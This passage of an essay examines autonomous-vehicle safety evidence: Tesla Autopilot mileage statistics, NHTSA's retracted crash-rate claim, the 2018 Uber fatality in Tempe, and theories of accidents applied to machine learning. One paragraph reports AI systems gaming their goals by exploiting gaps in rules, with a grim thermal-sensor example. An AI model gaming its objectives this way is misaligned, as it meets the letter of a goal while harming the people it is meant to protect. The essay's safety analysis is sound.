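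The calculation is quite short. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the probability *p* of a death in any one mile was about 0.0000000109. A fleet that is exactly as dangerous as this will get through *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet with no deaths is at least as safe as human drivers, we need *n* to be large enough that this probability falls to 5%:

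*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p* ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, a figure that Engineering360's *Not Enough Testing of Autonomous Cars* (2016) also reports.

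*Autonomous vehicles and fatal accidents* (2016), a forum discussion of the crash, quotes Tesla's statement that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot. At the national rate, we would expect about 1.4 deaths in that distance. One death is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about a fiftieth of the national average and four times the average, so the mileage was too low to show whether Autopilot was safer.

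It may not have been the first such death. A Tesla driver in China died in January 2016 after hitting a road-sweeper, also reportedly on Autopilot, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. Counting that death raises the rate to about 1.5 per 100 million miles, worse than the national average. The comparison also favors Tesla, because it compares new, expensive cars on roads that suit Autopilot with all vehicles on all roads.

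To get around the shortage of miles, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags will go on protecting people whoever is driving. Crashes are more common, so about a million miles would be enough, or a year's driving for 100 cars. This is sensible for ordinary crashes, but it assumes that an automated car's crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of other cars. A car that avoids many minor crashes but occasionally drives under a truck at full speed would do well on Bishop's measure.

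Thomas added that the cars would need to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers. Squair (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, agreed that the estimate needed "a bunch of assumptions", but said he would be comfortable after a couple of months of realistic road trials. Later that day he added that he did not see as much value as others might in test programmes of many millions of trips.

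This is much too relaxed as a judgement about deaths. Bishop's fleet would cover about 170,000 miles in two months. Even a fleet a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would have about a five in six chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. Grazebrook (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, also wondered whether realistic trials would put the public at any less risk than a gradual, well-monitored release.

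Squair had a better reason to be unimpressed by mileage, though he did not give it in that exchange. In *Another unbelievable failure (file system overflow)*, Squair (2015) had observed that major software failures seem to accompany changes in how or where people use a system. He wondered how Google's car would cope with a temporary bypass in Marseille at rush hour, or with shared streets in Mumbai. If he is right, ten million easy miles are weaker evidence of safety than a few thousand difficult ones. Squair also wanted mathematical proofs of the software, although Ellims (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, doubted that a proof could cover what a machine had learned.

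For a while, Squair seemed to have been right about the benefits. In January 2017 NHTSA reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The agency had counted crashes that set off an airbag and compared the number per mile driven before and after installation. The figure covered all driving in those cars, whether or not Autosteer was on.

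Randy Whitfield, a statistician at Quality Control Systems, asked for the data and got it 641 days later, after a lawsuit. For more than half of the cars, Tesla had apparently not reported the mileage at which it installed Autosteer. NHTSA had recorded the miles it couldn't classify as zero, which removed many more miles from the "before" group than from the "after" group. Suppose some cars had ten crashes in 10 million miles before the update. If 5 million of those miles are missing, the crash rate before the update appears twice as high as it was, and the update seems to halve the rate even if it had no effect.

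Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete records from both periods. Among these, Whitfield found that the rate of airbag crashes had risen by 59%. That figure is also weak evidence, because it comes from only 13% of the cars, which may be unusual. But it leaves the 40% claim with very little support, and according to Safety Research & Strategies, NHTSA had already backed away from that claim by May 2018.

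Squair's remark about risk homeostasis gives another reason for doubt. If drivers relax as the car improves, they can offset some of the added safety. NHTSA cites a General Motors study in which drivers may have taken long glances away from the road slightly more often when the automatic lane-centring was perfect than when it was imperfect. This is a small effect in one study, but it is consistent with risk homeostasis.

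It also matters which technology the claim is about. Templeton (2016), in *Understanding the massive gulf between the Tesla Autopilot and a real robocar*, described Autopilot as only a "distant cousin" of a driverless car, since it had no laser scanner and did not use a map to understand the road. This difference affects the statistics. A company that runs cars with nobody at the wheel can count the machine's errors. With Autopilot, the driver prevents some crashes that the machine would have caused and misses others, so the record measures the driver and the machine together. Good results from a driverless taxi service would therefore be weak evidence about a car that relies on its owner to watch the road.

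In February 2026 Tesla was selling "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a package that steers on nearly all roads and is much more capable than the 2016 system. *Tesla Autopilot*, an encyclopaedia article, classes it at Level 2, the same level as the 2016 system, so the driver must still pay attention all the time.

### Grounding the reckless

Squair's proposal to ground reckless users sounds like the blaming of operators that Perrow warned against, because Tesla had designed a system that made inattention easy.

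The two are arguably compatible. Perrow objected to judging the Three Mile Island operators by what they could not have known. Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, told the list about a Tesla that had passed him in rush-hour traffic near San Francisco while the person behind the wheel read a stack of papers held in both hands, and he saw that person's head bob once. The person did not need hindsight to know better, because the car's messages included an instruction to hold the wheel.

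Taking the feature away also differs from blaming someone after an accident, because it removes a danger before anyone is hurt and the driver can still use the car. Other people are at risk too. Brown's car travelled about 910 feet after the impact, and *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent* asks what would have happened if it had hit a pedestrian when it left the road. Squair made his suggestion in the same message that criticised Tesla for ignoring aviation and rail, so he was not using the drivers to excuse the design.

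Tesla soon did something similar. From September 2016, a driver who received three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. This was milder than Squair's idea, because it applied to everyone and was brief. If Brown had driven the same way under the new rule, he would probably have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck.

But he might well have driven differently. The lockout used the same steering-wheel sensor as before, so a driver who wanted to keep Autosteer only had to touch the wheel sooner. The rail industry had the same problem, but the threat of losing Autosteer gave drivers more reason to learn the trick.

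The proposal also depends on there being only a small cadre of offenders, a claim Squair qualified with "apparently". NHTSA described distractions as long as Brown's as uncommon but foreseeable, and said that manufacturers have a responsibility to design for the inattentive driver. If ordinary owners also become inattentive, barring the worst of them from Autopilot would not remove most of the danger. The NTSB's chairman, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, said that safeguards should have prevented Brown from using the system on certain roads. Such safeguards would have been simpler than Squair's "simplest solution", because Tesla would not have had to identify reckless drivers.

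The lockout did not end this kind of crash. On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

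## Machine learning and the accident theories, 2016 to 2026

Tesla's camera software was a learned component. On the mailing list in July 2016, Ellims raised the problem of testing such components, but Squair did not discuss it in his long message of 20 July, which was mostly about drivers.

Squair returned to automated cars in March 2018, after one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat at the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. On 22 March, after seeing video from inside the car, Squair wrote in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018) that the operator was obviously distracted, as Martyn Thomas had predicted in a lecture. Squair also looked forward to the first cases of human drivers "bullying AI on the road", another of Thomas's predictions.

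On 24 March Squair predicted that Uber would lose in a civil court. If the court decided that the operator was only supervising, Uber had devised a way of supervising an unsafe device that "demonstrably doesn't work", and arguably should have known this. If the court blamed the operator alone, Uber would still be liable for its worker's actions. Green recounts in *Death By Uber 1* that the operator later faced criminal charges and Uber did not, but that doesn't test a forecast about civil liability.

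Others on the list shared his view of the supervision. Ladkin replied that engineers had known about such weaknesses for more than 40 years. Michael Jackson thought supervising was worse than a driving instructor's job, because an instructor can at least tell the learner to slow down.

Neither of Squair's messages discusses how the car had learned to recognise things. Other people made the arguments about learned components.

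### When data replaces the specification

Engineers normally check a program against a specification, a document that describes what it should do. Ellims pointed out in 2016 that a neural network, which learns from examples, has no such document. Its specification is in effect the size and completeness of two sets of examples, one for training the network and one for testing it. Ellims asked how big these sets need to be, how to measure their variety, and whether developers could make test pictures by changing the colours and backgrounds in the training pictures. An update to the network might also change what a car does without changing any code.

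On the podcast Building Better Systems, Iain Whiteside gave the example of a requirement to detect every car in a scene. People draw boxes around the cars in a large set of pictures, and developers choose a cost function, a formula that scores the network's mistakes during training. These take the place of a written rule. If nearly all the pictures show cars from behind, the developers have in effect asked for a network that detects the backs of cars.

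*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) traces the problem to the jobs people give these machines. Someone who agrees to drive from York to London fills in many details that nobody mentioned. A computer doing the driving has to settle those details without a person's understanding of what they mean.

Developers can also state a goal exactly and still get it wrong. In November 2018 the list discussed a database of AI systems that had found unexpected ways to meet their goals. Walter (2018), in *AI and safety*, observed that none seemed to have broken a rule, and that they had instead exposed gaps in the rules. If a rule defined harm as a thermal sensor reading outside a certain range, Walter suggested, a machine could cut off someone's head, keep it in a slow cooker at the right setting, and count the person as perfectly safe.

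This resembles the Mars Polar Lander, whose software met a faulty requirement. Squair had complained in 2005 that safety standards pay too little attention to wrong requirements. His complaint seems more serious for learned components, though he didn't say so in these messages. Engineers could find and rewrite the lander's faulty requirement after the crash, but a learned component may fail because nobody thought to collect a certain kind of picture, with no written requirement to correct. Omission neglect probably makes this worse, since people who miss three absent branches on a one-page diagram are unlikely to notice what is absent from a million photographs.

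Engineers on the list disagreed about what to do. Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, wanted to apply the existing standard, IEC 61508, which requires an engineer to assess the risk of using a network in a particular part of a system. If the risk is too high, the engineer must reduce it or remove the network. NASA and Boeing had successfully flown an MD-11 airliner whose neural-network controls could steer it with engine thrust alone. Even so, Ladkin would only "maybe" accept a network in flight controls, and only if its training had finished beforehand. Aviation regulators want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion per flying hour, and nobody can demonstrate that for a network that is still learning.

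Chambers went further in 2022. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had said that nobody yet knows how to specify an AI, and Chambers added that nobody can therefore validate one. Chambers argued that regulators should ban safety-critical control systems from using any AI that developers cannot validate, which at that time meant all AI. Koopman (2022), in *AI in self-driving cars*, shared many of these concerns but thought the situation was more complicated, partly because car companies differed widely in how seriously they took safety.

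Chambers's argument is too broad, because nobody can fully specify a human driver either. We license people after a short test and rely on speed limits, seat belts and other protections to reduce the harm from their mistakes. Ladkin's question about where the network sits in the system is more useful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reason similarly in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They think engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component and cannot get it for machine learning, so they want systems to depend on learned parts as little as possible. For example, an engineer might let a simple conventional braking system overrule the network.

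### Is a misperception a normal accident?

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, argue that Perrow's theory applies to AI and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. They make a fairly good case that AI systems are complex. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each step before passing it on. A single neural network now does the whole job, with no such checkpoints. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody can tell from them why the model produced a given output.

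They conceded that AI models in 2023 were not tightly coupled, since few systems connected one model to another. But they expected this to change, and cited a conference panelist who had suggested combining self-driving cars with language models.

They also add two properties to Perrow's. One is availability, since anyone can download a model but few people can get a nuclear reactor. The other is incompleteness, meaning that AI systems work only up to some level of accuracy, whereas we would hardly accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time.

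Most of their examples are not normal accidents. A translation program turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which got an innocent man into trouble. A child asked Amazon's voice assistant for a song and got pornography. Perrow had a separate category, the component failure accident, for cases where parts fail in a sequence that the designers could expect. That category is a much better fit for a bad translation that somebody believes. A better translation program would have prevented the mistake, whereas Perrow's main point was that improving the parts doesn't prevent normal accidents.

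The number of parameters is also a poor measure of interactive complexity, because all of them are in a single part of the system. Nobody can trace what happens inside a network, but from outside, a network that mislabels a pedestrian looks like any other faulty part, and engineers can plan for such faults.

Their concession about coupling quickly became outdated, because developers now routinely connect models to other models and to ordinary software. These connections are not always tight. Two models have plenty of slack between them if one drafts an order and the other checks it overnight, but almost none if they control a car's brakes. Bianchi and colleagues suggest adding slack with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. That would stop a child from ordering toys, but it wouldn't help in the last second before a crash, and someone who has pressed "yes" a hundred times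 will probably stop reading the question.

We need to know how large the daily chance of an accident is and whether we can reduce it. Knowing that an accident is only a matter of time adds little, because the same is true of ordinary failures. Something with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each day has about a 63% chance of happening within 10,000 days. Williams and Yampolskiy make more modest use of Perrow's normal accident theory, combining it with high-reliability theory to show which properties of an AI system need attention, without looking for a single root cause.

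### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The Uber crash is a better test of the theories, because much more went wrong than one mislabelled object. Macrae reanalysed the crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), using 48 public reports from federal investigators, Uber and the press.

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, which detected and classified objects, predicted where each would go, and then planned the car's path. It based each prediction on the object's recent movements and on a goal it assumed for objects of that class. According to the NTSB, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a dry, lit road.

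| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detected Herzberg. It then switched between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classed her as "other", treated her as a stationary object in its lane and slightly changed its planned path |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classed her as a bicycle and identified an emergency, then began a one-second delay |
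| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded for the operator |
| Impact | The car hit her at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

Each time the system reclassified her, it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crossing, so it didn't consider that a person in the road might be trying to cross.

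Uber had added the delay to stop the car from braking violently for false alarms. At 39 mph, a car covers 57 feet in a second. When the delay ended, the system still did not brake hard, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking once a crash was imminent and expected the operator to intervene. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it was off whenever Uber's system was on.

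Herzberg needed about another half a second to walk the 2.1 feet that would have got her clear. If the car had taken roughly 9% longer to cover that last stretch of road, she would probably have lived.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had 152 hours of experience with the car driving itself and, according to Green, had completed 72 routine laps of the circuit. She looked away from the road 23 times in the last three minutes, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television programme. Five months earlier Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no routine way of checking whether the remaining operator was watching the road.

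Uber also had no safety management system and no manager dedicated to test safety. Engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned Herzberg's impairment, her crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

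### What each theory explains

Perrow's theory fits the last few seconds well. The changing labels made the prediction poor, the poor prediction hid the emergency, and the delay used up most of the remaining time. Macrae calls this a failure cascade and draws on Perrow to explain it. The system was also tightly coupled, since nobody could have worked out in 1.2 seconds what was going on.

But Uber's engineers had chosen most of these links. They knew about the delay, they knew the Volvo brakes were off, and they had put an operator in the car because they expected the software to fail sometimes. A car that misjudges a pedestrian while its operator looks away is close to what Perrow called a component failure accident. The software's loss of tracking history each time it relabelled an object looks more like a hidden interaction, but a test with someone walking a bicycle across a track might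 well have revealed it. Nobody at Uber seems to have foreseen the whole combination, but that doesn't mean nobody could have, so the crash is weak evidence that such accidents are inevitable.

High-reliability theory explains more about the company. Unlike the seaman who can abort a carrier landing, Uber's operators could not halt testing when they saw a safety problem. Uber had also given up the redundancy of a second operator, and managers reportedly did not always act quickly on safety incidents. AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) had already drawn lessons about AI from high-reliability research, and these comparisons suggest that this approach was sound.

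The crash also exposes a problem with how the school picks its organisations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a test from Roberts, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe circuit about 50,000 times. If each lap counts as one chance to kill somebody, Uber would have met that standard on this circuit the day before the crash.

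The school also has little to offer on the software, since nobody knows a learned component as thoroughly as carrier crews know their equipment. Even a very attentive operator in Tempe could not have known that the car had identified an emergency and was waiting, because it gave no alert. City streets also allow much less separation than air traffic control, which Dulac and colleagues say is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct their mistakes.

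STAMP gives the most complete account, since it covers the car and the company in the same terms. The car's model of the road contained a stationary object where a woman was walking. Vasquez presumably thought that the car was coping, and had no feedback to correct her. Managers had no regular information about whether operators were paying attention, and Arizona had no system for monitoring the safety of the tests. The engineers relied on the operator to make up for the software's limits without any assurance that she could. Squair's remark about a method of supervision that doesn't work makes a similar point, though not in Leveson's terms.

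STAMP does not cover why the system kept reclassifying Herzberg, or how often it would do the same with other people. That may not matter much for this crash, because the decisions to discard her tracking history, wait one second and leave hard braking to the operator were apparently ordinary design choices, which engineers could have read and changed. Mislabelling her was only the start of the trouble, so people who cite Tempe as proof of the dangers of machine learning should be more careful.

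In 2024 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the way armed forces acquire software explains military accidents better than either Perrow or the high-reliability school does. The comparison with Uber is loose, since Uber was not an army and built its own driving system, but how software reaches its users is a good question to ask about Tempe. Uber's operators met jaywalkers regularly and trained to look out for them, yet its engineers had built a system that did not account for jaywalkers crossing. Somebody needed to pass the operators' knowledge on to the engineers. Frequent updates alone would not have done this, since Uber could already release new software easily.

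### Looking for hazards before the crash

Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, is meant to find such problems in advance. An analyst takes each command in the system and asks whether it would be dangerous if it didn't come, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, lasted too long or stopped too soon. For Uber's brakes, an analyst asking about timing would have found the one-second delay. Asking about a missing command would have led the analyst to consider the operator, and then what happens if she is looking at her phone. The analyst could have asked all this without understanding the neural network, which is a large part of the method's appeal for machine learning. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues more broadly for looking at AI hazards in terms of the whole system.

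MIT PSAS, a group at MIT that promotes Leveson's methods, lists a thesis from May 2025 that applied STPA to automated high-speed rail. The analysis found cases in which the system fails to detect a passenger caught between the train and the platform doors, and others in which spoken instructions conflict with signals and delay the driver. These cases could happen without any part failing. The thesis recommended new monitoring functions, clearer instructions and stronger software logic. Such an analysis is useful at the design stage, when changes cost less, but the thesis dealt with automation in general, not with learned components. A list of scenarios also doesn't show how likely they are, or whether the recommended changes would prevent accidents.

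STPA can produce a requirement that the car must brake in time for anyone in the road, but if the car relies on a learned component, somebody still has to show that the network will recognise people in the dark, in costumes, or pushing bicycles hung with shopping bags. This raises again the questions Ellims asked in 2016, which are still open, judging by the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). It calls for new learning algorithms and theory for this kind of work, and warns that a model trained to be robust may be so conservative that it performs poorly. Uber had a version of that problem when its cars braked for false alarms, and it introduced the delay to solve it. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* still said that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work sharply limits its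 benefits.

Engineers can make a system safer before solving all of this. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, an independent emergency brake can stop a car whatever mistake the network has made. The two computers might then send the brakes conflicting orders, as Perrow would warn, but a rule that either one can stop the car is fairly simple. It would also cause some unnecessary stops, which Uber was trying to avoid. The approach is harder to use in an aircraft, which can't just stop when its computers give conflicting orders.
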